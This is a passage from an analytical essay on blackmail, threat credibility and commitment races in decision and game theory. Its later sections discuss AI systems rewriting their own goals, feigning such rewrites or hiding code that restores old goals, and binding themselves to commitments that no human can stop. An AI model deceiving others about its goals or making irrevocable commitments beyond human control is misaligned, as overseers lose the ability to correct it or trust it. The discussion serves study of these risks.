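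A commenter on Schwarz's review makes a stronger version of this reply. If the blackmailer is infallible, the commenter argues, it is logically impossible for a refuser to receive a letter, so it makes no sense to count that case against her. If he is fallible, a few refusers do receive letters, but FDT still does better overall. Schwarz answers that he meant the fallible version, in which a refuser can receive a letter. He accepts that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't accept that this average is the right test of a decision theory.

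Another reply, which a commenter there attributes to the LessWrong user dxu, is that the target shouldn't assume she is real. She may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, and her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

dxu's idea has a less mysterious version. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that if a predictor simulates someone so accurately that the simulation is conscious, CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. By the same reasoning, an extortion target who might be the simulation has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because her refusal could stop the extorter from sending the real letter. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, the paper argues that CDT is right to recommend taking both boxes. It leaves open whether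 FDT gives the better answer in any case between these two. An extorter who has only noticed that people like the Countess usually pay is much closer to sorting than to simulating.

FDT's reply assumes that we should score agents from before the letter arrives, that the extorter's forecast depends on how the target decides, and that refusing carries no other penalty. Schwarz challenges the last assumption with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone now takes both boxes, but those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. A commenter replies that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas demons of this kind are rare. That seems right, but it means FDT's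 advantage depends on the world we happen to live in, which is roughly what Schwarz was claiming.

### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Seeing refusal as a kind of cooperation with one's past self also suggests a way to settle the dispute. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment would cover when to commit one's future self to irrational ones. The Countess could then agree with Schwarz that refusing is irrational and still refuse out of loyalty to her past self.

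Much of the disagreement disappears on this reading. Both sides accept that the Countess should bind herself early if she can, that known refusers get fewer letters, and that someone who has already received a letter loses less by paying. "Rationally irrational" describes her about as well as "rational" does. Gauthier suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in both his work and Parfit's. Parfit disagreed, saying that he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it only stipulated what a word means.

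But the two sides would still give some people different advice. Suppose the Countess had never thought about blackmail or made any commitment before the letter came. Under FDT, she should refuse if the Baron's forecast depended on how she decides. Schwarz and Parfit tell her to pay, and calling refusal a form of loyalty doesn't settle which advice she should take.

Whether we call refusal rational may also affect whether the Countess can refuse at all. For the sake of argument, Parfit assumed that people couldn't become threat-ignorers, or convince others that they had, unless they believed ignoring threats was rational. If that is true of the Countess, persuading her that refusal is irrational but loyal would make her easier to extort. Parfit later called it implausible that people can never acquire a disposition they think it irrational to act on, though he allowed that doing so might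 take something like drugs or hypnosis.

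## How can a costly threat or a costly refusal be believed?

No matter how the Countess becomes a refuser, her policy protects her only if the Baron believes in it before he threatens her. The Baron must likewise make his threat believable. Cold War strategists studied the threatener's problem first, asking how a government could make anyone believe a nuclear threat that would be ruinous to carry out. Most of their answers turned out to work for targets too.

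Ellsberg took up the question in 1959, as a young economist at Harvard. According to History News Network, he lectured on blackmail and on madness to Henry Kissinger's seminar there, then gave a public lecture series in Boston called "The Art of Coercion".

### The critical risk

In the game from Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail, the victim either complies or resists, and the threatener either punishes her or accepts her answer. She can't be sure what he would do if she resisted, so she weighs the certain loss from complying against the chance of punishment. The critical risk is the probability of punishment at which complying and resisting are equally bad for her. If she thinks punishment is more likely than that, she is better off complying.

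Let p be the probability that the Baron exposes the Countess if she refuses. Her expected loss is pH if she refuses and C if she pays. She should therefore pay when pH is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H. This threshold, her critical risk, is 10% when C is 10 and H is 100.

So the Baron only has to make her think there is a better than one-in-ten chance that he would ruin himself. A chance of just over 1% would be enough if he asked for 1 instead of 10, or if he still asked for 10 but could inflict a harm of 1,000.

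InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by Tim Harford about Ellsberg's lecture, describes a robbery in which the critical risk was close to zero. In December 1958, an elderly woman put a glass of colorless liquid on a bank counter and gave the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it at him. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, so a quick-thinking teller might have refused. But the money wasn't his, so he lost almost nothing by complying, and even a slight chance that she meant it was reason enough to do so. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, her glass held tap water.

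A blackmailer's threat to reveal a secret is harder to make believable. Once the secret is out, the victim has nothing left to lose by going to the police, a point Harford credits to the judge Richard Posner. So K is above zero even for a blackmailer with no secrets of his own.

All this assumes that the Baron keeps quiet once he has his money. Suppose instead that he exposes the Countess with probability q after she pays. Her expected loss from paying is then C + qH, so she should pay only if p − q is greater than C/H. If q is 5%, p has to be above 15%. A threatener who seems equally likely to expose her whether or not she pays gives her no reason to pay. Schelling (1980) made the same point about nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict*, arguing that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies.

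Ellsberg names four main ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg remarks that Hitler appeared irrational because he was. He calls blackmail an art and concludes that logic can't settle whether it will succeed, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

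A target can influence the threatener's estimates too. Suppose a Baron gains 10 if the target gives in and loses 100 if the target refuses. If he thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance of refusal, he can expect binding himself to a threat to lose him 1 on average.

### The advantage of having fewer options

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his choices. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 including the lost bet, so he is telling the truth when he says he won't pay it. Once the seller sees the bet, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

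Schelling also points out a weakness in the bet. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, so a forfeit of this kind is binding only if the person who holds it would refuse such an offer.

He compares commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which party to an accident had the final opportunity to prevent it. A bargainer who commits himself leaves that opportunity to the other side. Once the Baron has given the letters to his agent, only the Countess can prevent the scandal. If she had already made herself unable to pay, and the Baron knew it, only he could have prevented the scandal, by keeping the letters.

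Each of the main devices works for either of them:

| Device | How a threatener uses it | How a target uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up an option | Hands the letters to an agent who will publish unless paid | Puts the money behind a time lock that she can't open |
| Putting up a forfeit | Bets a large sum that he will carry out the threat | Bets a large sum that she will never pay |
| Cutting communication | Sends the demand, then makes himself unreachable | Makes herself unreachable before any demand arrives |
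| Seeming unable to respond to incentives | Looks too reckless to care about his own losses | Looks too obstinate or confused to heed a threat |

The target's commitment is simpler than the extortionist's. The Countess needs only to rule out paying, while the Baron has to bind himself both to expose her if she refuses and to keep quiet if she pays. But she has to commit before he does. Schelling warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat. His example is a police officer who writes a car's license number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so that he can no longer let the driver off by the time the driver can threaten him.

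The secret ballot protects voters differently. A voter can refuse or comply as she likes, but she can't prove which she did. A thug can't tell disobedient voters from obedient ones, so p and q are equal and his threat of punishment gives nobody a reason to obey.

A threatener who can't commit himself may still be able to divide his threat into smaller ones. Schelling observes that the first few are easier to believe, because carrying them out serves as a lesson. Suppose the Baron has ten letters, and publishing each would cost him and the Countess 10. He can publish one and still threaten her with 90 worth of harm. If this convinces her, she would pay any sum below 90 to stop him, so he could recover several times the 10 he lost. With only one letter, he would have nothing left to threaten her with after publishing it. Targets can sometimes divide their actions too. If the threatener has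 only one large punishment available, a target who defies him in small steps may never do anything dramatic enough for him to use it.

### Parfit's armed robber

Schelling's list of ways to evade extortion includes isolating oneself, breaking the hand that signs one's checks, and drugging one's brain. Parfit's story "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" centers on the drug.

A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. If the owner obeys, the robber may take the gold and then kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car to the police. He may also kill one child if the owner refuses, to show that he means what he says. Here p and q are both high, and the owner gains little safety by handing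 over the gold.

The owner then swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, the owner says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats can no longer make the owner open the safe, so the robber can only leave before the police come. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who no longer seems likely to write down the car's number. The owner may hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, so Parfit considers this a small risk.

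Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational for the owner under any plausible theory of rationality. It certainly is under CDT, because taking the drug changes what the robber does next.

The drug protects the owner because threats can no longer move him and the robber knows it. Gauthier objected that the owner's crazy behavior is what convinces the robber, which would make it useful and therefore rational. Parfit replied by changing the story so that the robber watches the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. The owner still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but this now achieves nothing, since the robber already knows that threats won't work.

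The drug could therefore fail if the robber didn't see the bottle and thought the madness was an act, because he might shoot a child to test it. It could also fail if it wore off while he still had time to repeat the threat, or if he enjoyed killing.

The owner takes the drug after hearing the threat, which Schelling's advice would suggest is too late, but it works because the robber can still change his mind. If the robber had rigged a gun to fire at the children unless the safe opened, and could no longer disarm it, the drug would have guaranteed their deaths.

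### Rewriting one's own goals

The drug makes the owner unresponsive to everything, including good offers and useful warnings. He might stay inside if the house caught fire. A better device would change only how he responds to threats.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make its refusal believable by editing its utility function, the formula that specifies what it cares about. It would give a large negative value to conceding to blackmail and let potential blackmailers see the change. In their story, an AGI starts out caring only about paperclips. It later worries that someone could extort concessions by threatening to destroy paperclips or kill people, so it gives itself an "enormous" dislike of giving in. This serves the goals it had before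 the change, because blackmailers will then leave it alone.

The dislike does have to be enormous. The Countess's penalty of 95 for paying was enough to defeat a demand for 10, but a Baron who knew about it could ask for 4 instead. She would then be at −99 if she paid and −100 if she refused, so she would pay. To rule out every demand, the penalty must be at least as large as H, and larger still against anyone who could do her more harm.

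Miller and colleagues think a change of goals might also protect an AGI from "Pascal's mugging", in which someone with almost no credibility threatens an astronomically large harm. The critical risk, C/H, shrinks toward zero as the threatened harm grows, so an agent that only compared the two sides of the formula might hand over its resources on a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat was real.

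Specifying what the AGI should dislike is harder. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent who won't accept less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, and a barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95 is making an ordinary sale. The AGI should also stay willing to bribe some enemies to become allies, which a crude ban on paying hostile agents would prevent.

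Armstrong's condition that surrender must leave the target worse off than if there had been no threat excludes the barista, since her customers would rather buy the coffee than never have met her. It doesn't settle the $100 case, because an agent who accepts $20 is better off than if there had been nothing to divide, but worse off than with an equal split. A commenter in the online discussion *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that people call something blackmail when someone threatens to make them worse off than under an outcome both sides already expect. Between strangers, that outcome is usually to leave each other alone, though the commenter notes that it can change. This seems a fair description of how people use the word, but an AGI that relied on it would have to know which outcome to treat as expected in every negotiation, and extorters would have good reason to dispute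 its answer.

The AGI also has to prove that it has changed. Miller and colleagues point out that it would do even better by convincing everyone of a change it hadn't made. It might even make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old goals. Other agents should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a community of AGIs could let a trusted program inspect their code and report only their goals.

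### The limits of appearing irrational

People can't publish their source code, and leaders who try to look mad often fail to convince anyone. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) recounts that Richard Nixon reportedly wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. But it also cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership couldn't persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how US adversaries might behave, not as advice to American policymakers.

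A convincing reputation for madness can also backfire. In separate statistical work, McManus found that such a reputation makes general deterrence more likely to fail and rarely helps in a crisis. The critical-risk formula suggests one reason. McManus quotes Ellsberg's description of an unpredictable blackmailer as someone "at least 1% likely to do anything", which includes punishing people who comply. If madness raises p and q equally, the target has no more reason to comply than before. And if q is high enough, the target may attack first, since complying no longer offers much safety. Schelling similarly worried that a country too capable of surprise attack may provoke an enemy that fears losing its own weapons into striking first.

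McManus argues that the most useful reputation is for caring extremely about one issue while still calculating rationally. Her example is Hitler during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when his opponents at first believed he felt this way about uniting German nationals. She cautions that other factors also affected the outcome. Volatility may also help, since psychological studies have found that displays of anger and unstable emotions can win concessions in negotiations.

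Her cases are about leaders who make demands, but the argument seems to apply to refusers too. The Countess is probably safer if people think she is obsessed with never paying blackmailers than if they think she is deranged. The Baron can predict how she will respond to a threat if she is merely obsessed, and he can still do ordinary business with her, such as buying a horse.

But the Baron can acquire an obsession too. If two agents each insist on 80% of the $100, both get nothing. Likewise, if the Baron has committed to exposing everyone who refuses and the Countess has committed to never paying, they both lose 100 unless one of them learns of the other's commitment in time.

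## What happens when the threatener commits first?

The Baron and the Countess can each defeat the other's commitment by committing first. One way to study this clash is to treat the choice of commitment as a separate game. The Baron either binds himself to the threat or leaves the Countess alone. She becomes either a complier, who pays if threatened, or a refuser, who never pays. The Baron's payoff again comes first in each cell.

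| | Countess is a complier | Countess is a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Baron binds himself | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| Baron leaves her alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither player could gain by switching while the other's choice stays the same. Two of the four outcomes are stable. In the first, the Baron threatens a complier. He would fall from 10 to 0 by leaving her alone, and she would fall from −10 to −100 by refusing. In the second, he leaves a refuser alone. He would fall from 0 to −100 by threatening her, and she would gain nothing by becoming a complier. The deterrence argument works only if the players end up in the second outcome, but the table alone gives no reason to expect that.

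### A refusal that nobody sees

The peaceful outcome is the more fragile of the two. If the Baron leaves the Countess alone, she gets 0 whether she is a refuser or a complier, but if he threatens her, she does 90 better as a complier. Compliance therefore weakly dominates refusal, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

Suppose the Countess thinks there is a probability e that the Baron has bound himself. Her expected payoff is −10e if her policy is to comply and −100e if it is to refuse. If e is 1%, these payoffs are −0.1 and −1. Complying is better for any e above zero, so if both players choose at the same time, a cautious Countess should comply.

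This reasoning assumes that her choice has no effect on e, which is true if the Baron can't see what she chooses. But if she becomes a refuser first and he finds out before acting, he leaves her alone, so refusing is the better policy. This holds even if a few Barons are reckless. Suppose a fraction e of Barons bind themselves without looking, while the rest look first and threaten only compliers. Every Baron then threatens a complier, so she always loses 10, while a refuser loses 100e on average. Refusing is better as long as e is below 10%, which is C/H, the critical risk from Ellsberg's lecture. When the Baron couldn't see her choice, a 1% chance that he was reckless was enough to make refusal a mistake. Here, with the same 1% chance, a refuser loses 1 on average and a complier loses 10.

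The Baron gains in the same way if she sees his commitment before choosing. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a leading firm and its rival. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017), the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment, and the follower must see it before moving.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) describes a small game in which both players can make a commitment like this. If neither commits, Row gets 1 and Column gets 3. Row can raise his payoff to 2 by convincing Column that he will take an action that would otherwise be a mistake. Column would like to commit to her usual action, which secures her the 3. If both commit but neither convinces the other, both get 0.

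### The Baron's four tactics

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong asks how the Baron would choose what to commit to. A tactic for the Baron specifies what he will do if the Countess pays and if she doesn't, so he has four to choose from.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
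| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron has to predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him, and this could go on forever. Armstrong avoids this by having the Baron assume that, whichever tactic he chooses, the Countess will know it and make her best reply. The Baron compares his four tactics this way and chooses blackmail, the only one that gets him more than 0.

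The Baron expects the Countess to pay, so his own loss from exposure doesn't affect his decision. Armstrong points out that the Baron could threaten to reveal the affair and then burn down his own palace, and the added loss would make no difference as long as he could still commit himself.

Armstrong says that the Baron has a "superior epistemic vantage", a term he takes from Yudkowsky. In the version with computer programs, the players can read each other's code. The Countess's program works out which tactic the Baron will use, treats it as fixed, and picks the best reply. The Baron's program checks that hers works this way, then picks the tactic that leads to the best reply for him. Both programs predict each other correctly, but only the Baron's takes into account how the other will react to its choice.

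The positions could be reversed. If the Baron's program accepted the Countess's policy as fixed, and she chose that policy with his reaction in mind, she would choose to refuse whatever he did, and he would leave her alone. But they can't both hold the vantage at once. The Baron holds it only if the Countess treats his tactic as settled, and the same applies in reverse. An agent who treats the other's choice as settled isn't also choosing in order to change it. If both act as though they hold the vantage, at least one of them is wrong about the other, and a committed threat may meet a committed refusal. Armstrong first argued that they can't both hold it because the two programs would loop forever. He later corrected himself, since only certain naive programs loop, whereas the contradiction is general.

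Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the model shows only that a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed. The Baron wins if he has the vantage, but nothing guarantees he will have it. That seems right, and it makes the model less alarming than it looks, because the Baron's victory follows from an assumption about how the Countess reasons. A different Countess might refuse even after learning of his commitment.

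Armstrong also gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who can hold the vantage over the Baron. The Archduke announces that he will shoot the Baron for choosing blackmail or blabbermouth, but not for choosing either of the other two tactics. The Baron then does best by keeping quiet. The Archduke has to punish the blackmail itself, because threatening to shoot the Baron only for revealing the affair would just raise K, and a Baron who could still commit himself would go ahead with the blackmail.

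### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The Archduke is threatening the Baron over a commitment. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study such threats in general in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*. They define an absolute commitment as one that its maker can't revoke and that can depend on what other agents have committed to. Their main practical example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that everyone can read and that nobody, including its creator, can alter once it is running.

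A game about a coin illustrates the idea. One player has the coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other player then decides whether to trigger nuclear annihilation, which would be a catastrophe for both of them. Without commitments, annihilation is an empty threat, so the holder keeps the coin. But if the other player can first deploy a program that triggers annihilation automatically unless the coin arrives, the holder hands it over and annihilation is avoided.

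In the formal model, from *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), a game is a tree of possible moves, and a player commits by cutting off some of their own branches. In the coin game, the threatener cuts off the branch where he does nothing after the holder keeps the coin. Backward induction on the remaining tree then gives the new result. To find the best commitment, the paper adds an opening move at which the player chooses among all possible cuts, then solves the enlarged game the same way.

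When both players can commit, the result depends on who goes first. If the holder does, she commits to not handing over the coin. The threatener then can't gain anything from annihilation, and she keeps the coin. If the threatener goes first, his program applies to any program she deploys afterwards. A program that stopped her from handing over the coin would set off the annihilation, so she doesn't use one and hands it over.

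A threat can also target a commitment itself. A new British prime minister writes secret "letters of last resort" to submarine commanders, with orders to follow if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The prime minister might order retaliation, and that possibility is meant to deter a strike. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenseless. If Britain had committed first, it could have promised to forgo retaliation if its enemies did the same, and to attack them at once if they didn't.

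A policy of refusal is open to the same kind of attack, because it also works by deterrence. A Baron who committed early enough could threaten, before asking the Countess for anything, to expose her if she adopted the policy.

### How much is it worth to go first?

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach argue that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits them to nothing. But actually committing first can be worse than going later. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, anyone who commits first to a single move loses.

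Harrenstein and colleagues prove a more precise result for conditional commitments, such as "if you pay, I stay silent, and if you don't, I reveal". In a two-player game, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. The Baron's game fits the theorem, since each player does 10 better by going first.

With three players, committing first can hurt a player. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which two players, Row and Mat, have identical preferences. If Mat commits first, the third player can exploit his weak position, and Mat and Row get 1 each. If Row commits first and Mat last, Row can threaten the third player effectively, and Mat and Row get 2 each. So the Countess might do better to let a stronger ally commit first.

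An ally such as the Archduke has to commit before the Baron binds himself. In another three-player example, Landis and Schwartzbach find that an outsider can defeat a threat with a "threat to the threat", but only by committing before the threatener. If the outsider commits last, everyone knows that the outsider would have to carry out the counter-threat, at a loss, so the original threat still works.

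Threats against other people's commitments can also make money. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a cryptocurrency exchange as a row of popsicle sellers on a one-way boardwalk. A popsicle is worth 1 to a customer at the first stall and a little less at each later stall, because she has to wait. Suppose it is worth 0.9 at the second stall. The first seller can charge only about 0.1, since the customer could walk on and buy a popsicle from the second for almost nothing. But if he can make an absolute commitment, he threatens to undercut any seller who doesn't commit to a higher price than his. The others, who would have earned nothing anyway, commit to higher prices, and he charges the full 1. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could carry out this attack on the blockchains of 2024, but warned that better ones might allow it.

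Some rules give the first committer no such advantage. In their earlier paper, Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can threaten not to deliver unless the buyer commits to filing a false complaint, which costs the buyer a deposit. In the other, an outside arbiter settles disputes and occasionally makes mistakes, so a false complaint could cost the seller money too and he has no reason to demand one. The order of commitments doesn't affect the second scheme's outcome.

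### The mayor and the crime boss

Imagine a city where hypnotic suggestions are unbreakable. A new mayor knows that several people plan to blackmail her, so she has herself hypnotized on a live broadcast never to give in. The blackmailers drop their plans. Because this works so well, every new mayor after her does the same.

The next candidate also has secrets, and the local crime boss knows them. The candidate isn't worried, because he plans to visit the hypnotist on his first day in office. On election night, he receives a video of the crime boss under hypnosis. The boss must now blackmail the new mayor, and he will carry out the threat even against a mayor who can't give in. With the usual payoffs, the mayor loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he goes to the hypnotist as planned.

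The mayor could have gone to the hypnotist on the day he announced his candidacy. But the boss could have gone before anyone announced, and a cautious politician could have gone before entering politics. Each side can answer the other's precaution by taking its own a step earlier, and logic alone sets no stopping point. The same problem arises with programs. If the mayor's program begins by running the boss's program to see what it will do, and the boss's begins by running the mayor's, neither ever finishes. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that the space of commitments that depend on other commitments is recursive and potentially infinite.

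Formal models avoid the regress by fixing the order in which players commit. Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances force or allow some players to commit before others, and don't ask how this comes about. But the mayor and the boss are fighting over who commits first.

The disadvantage of committing earlier is knowing less about the other side. A boss who visits the hypnotist before anyone has announced must bind himself to blackmail every future mayor, including any who have already bound themselves not to pay. With the usual payoffs, he gains on average only if fewer than 1 in 11 have done so. A future mayor faces a similar gamble, since the boss may have bound himself first.

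### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gamble will often tempt both sides to bind themselves too early. He is writing about "consequentialists", meaning agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, each wants to commit before it has to respond to the other's commitment.

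Who commits "first" depends on when each side learns of the other's commitment, not strictly on clock time. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* explained that one side wins by making the other learn of its commitment before the other can commit. Kokotajlo similarly says that each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it thinks hard about its opponent, since thinking might reveal a commitment that it would then have to respect.

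The running example shows how two sensible gambles can end in disaster. Suppose the Baron thinks there is a 5% chance that the Countess is already a refuser, and expects to gain nothing if he waits. Binding himself gives him a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 4.5. The Countess thinks there is a 5% chance that the Baron has already bound himself, and that otherwise he will look first and threaten her only if she is a complier. She expects to lose 5 as a refuser and 10 as a complier, so she binds herself to refuse. Neither has reasoned badly, but the Baron exposes her and they both lose 100.

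They could avoid this by finding out more before committing. But DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a bargainer who waits to learn the other side's demand can no longer influence it with a commitment of their own. A policy can therefore be the best choice given what an agent knew at the time, even though both sides would have preferred almost anything to the result. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he argues that nobody can rule them out, even between two updateless agents.

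Agents who only want to resist bullying can cause the same disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

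Both solutions are reasonable accounts of a fair split. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two agents must divide 100 units or get nothing, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, each gets two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for the agent who can use everything and 33 for the other. If the first agent insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands total 117 units, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

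The promise to punish turns this disagreement into a war. If both agents had refused to accept less than their fair share and done nothing more, they would have lost the 100 units but not fought. Two agents who only refuse threats can meet without harming each other, as long as neither mistakes an ordinary request for a threat. This is an advantage of refusal over retaliation, but it doesn't help a refuser who meets a Baron who has already committed himself.

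Economists have found a related problem in ordinary bargaining. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarizes a model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982, in which both sides try to commit themselves to a demand and each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance that they fail to agree. One explanation is that trying to commit looks safe when a bargainer can probably back out, so both sides try, and occasionally both get stuck.

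Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that they do happen, especially where there is no government, and that reputation restrains people but may not restrain advanced AI systems. People are also bad at binding themselves to carry out threats. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. An AI system might be able to do so by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can stop them, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

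An agent that can truly bind itself also has more to lose from a foolish commitment, so it might be slower to make one. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh this risk against the advantage of going first, but he thinks the pressure to commit will still make them act sooner than is good for them as a group. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he couldn't really commit to it.

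## Can a target ignore commitments made against it?

The mayor and the crime boss race to the hypnotist because each expects the other to give way to any commitment he learns about. An updateless mayor wouldn't give way. When the boss's video arrives, the mayor asks how he would have wanted to respond to such a video before he knew whether one would come. If he would have wanted to refuse, he refuses, even though the boss was hypnotized first. A boss who foresaw this would expect to lose 100 by binding himself and nothing by staying at home. Going first would then give him no advantage, so the mayor would have no reason to hurry.

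Defenders of this idea say that a target's response need not depend on when it learns of a commitment. The target can use information where that helps and ignore it where a habit of using it would invite threats.

Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. He was replying to Soto (2024), whose *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* sometimes describes such an agent as if it were afraid to learn things. An updateless Countess can open the Baron's letter and check that his agent really has instructions to publish. Soto accepted the correction but thought a problem remained, because an updateless agent still has to settle in advance which information its actions will depend on. The more information they depend on, the better it can avoid disasters, but the easier it is for others to manipulate. The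 Countess can't avoid this tradeoff by reading everything first and then deciding what to ignore, since that decision would itself depend on what she had read.

So an updateless Countess follows whichever policy looked best on her prior, meaning her beliefs before any letter came, and that policy may not be to refuse. If she thought then that more than 10% of Barons would bind themselves whatever her policy was, the best policy was to pay, so she pays. The proposal therefore depends on such Barons being rare.

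### The threatener can do the same

Barons who ignore the Countess's policy may not be rare, because they have the same reason to ignore it as she has to ignore their commitments. She refuses whatever the Baron has done, hoping that he will adapt, and he can threaten her whatever her policy is, in the same hope. DiGiovanni asks why a target should be confident that the threatener will make his best reply to her policy when she declines to make her best reply to his. A Baron who sees that she has committed to refuse might back off, but by the same reasoning, a Countess who sees that he has committed to the threat should pay.

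DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to keep going while the other swerves, and the worst result is that neither swerves. Each driver keeps going if his prior makes it likely enough that the other will swerve, and nothing guarantees that their priors won't lead both to keep going. Updatelessness helps with one kind of bad commitment, where an agent failed to think of something that a wiser version of itself would have considered. It doesn't help when both agents have thought carefully and, given their priors, still choose to keep going.

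If anything, the comparison with Chicken makes the Countess's position look stronger than it is. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves wins something, but refusing gains her nothing unless it changes what the Baron does. If his choice doesn't depend on her policy, she has no self-interested reason to refuse, while he still gains 10 by threatening a complier.

DiGiovanni doubts the argument that capable agents will all come to reason in the same way, and that a target who decides to refuse can therefore expect threateners to decide not to threaten. Two agents can endorse the same decision theory but model the situation differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories will expect different opponents. Even similar reasoning might not help. If the Baron and the Countess both think "I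 won't let my choice depend on yours", they both hold firm, and she loses 100 along with him.

She also has to convince the Baron that she is updateless. Acting on the latest news usually helps an agent, so DiGiovanni expects an agent to feel strong pressure to do so and others to doubt that it will resist. The Baron may not believe that she would give up 90 to honor a policy she formed before his letter arrived.

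### Acting as though one moved first

Philosophers noticed the danger well before anyone wrote about commitment races. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) replies to McClennen, the defender of resolute choice. Both hold that a player in a simultaneous game shouldn't choose as though he moved first and his opponent then watched and responded. If both drivers in Chicken choose this way, each drives straight because he expects the other to swerve, and they crash.

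Gibbard traces the mistake to a confusion between two kinds of "if". A driver who thinks that he and his opponent are both rational, and that the opponent can work out what is rational, may reasonably believe "if I'm going to drive straight on, he expects me to". The driver is treating his own choice as evidence of what the opponent expects. It doesn't follow that "if I were to drive straight on, he would expect it, and so would swerve". If swerving is the rational choice, the opponent expects him to swerve, and driving on would surprise the opponent.

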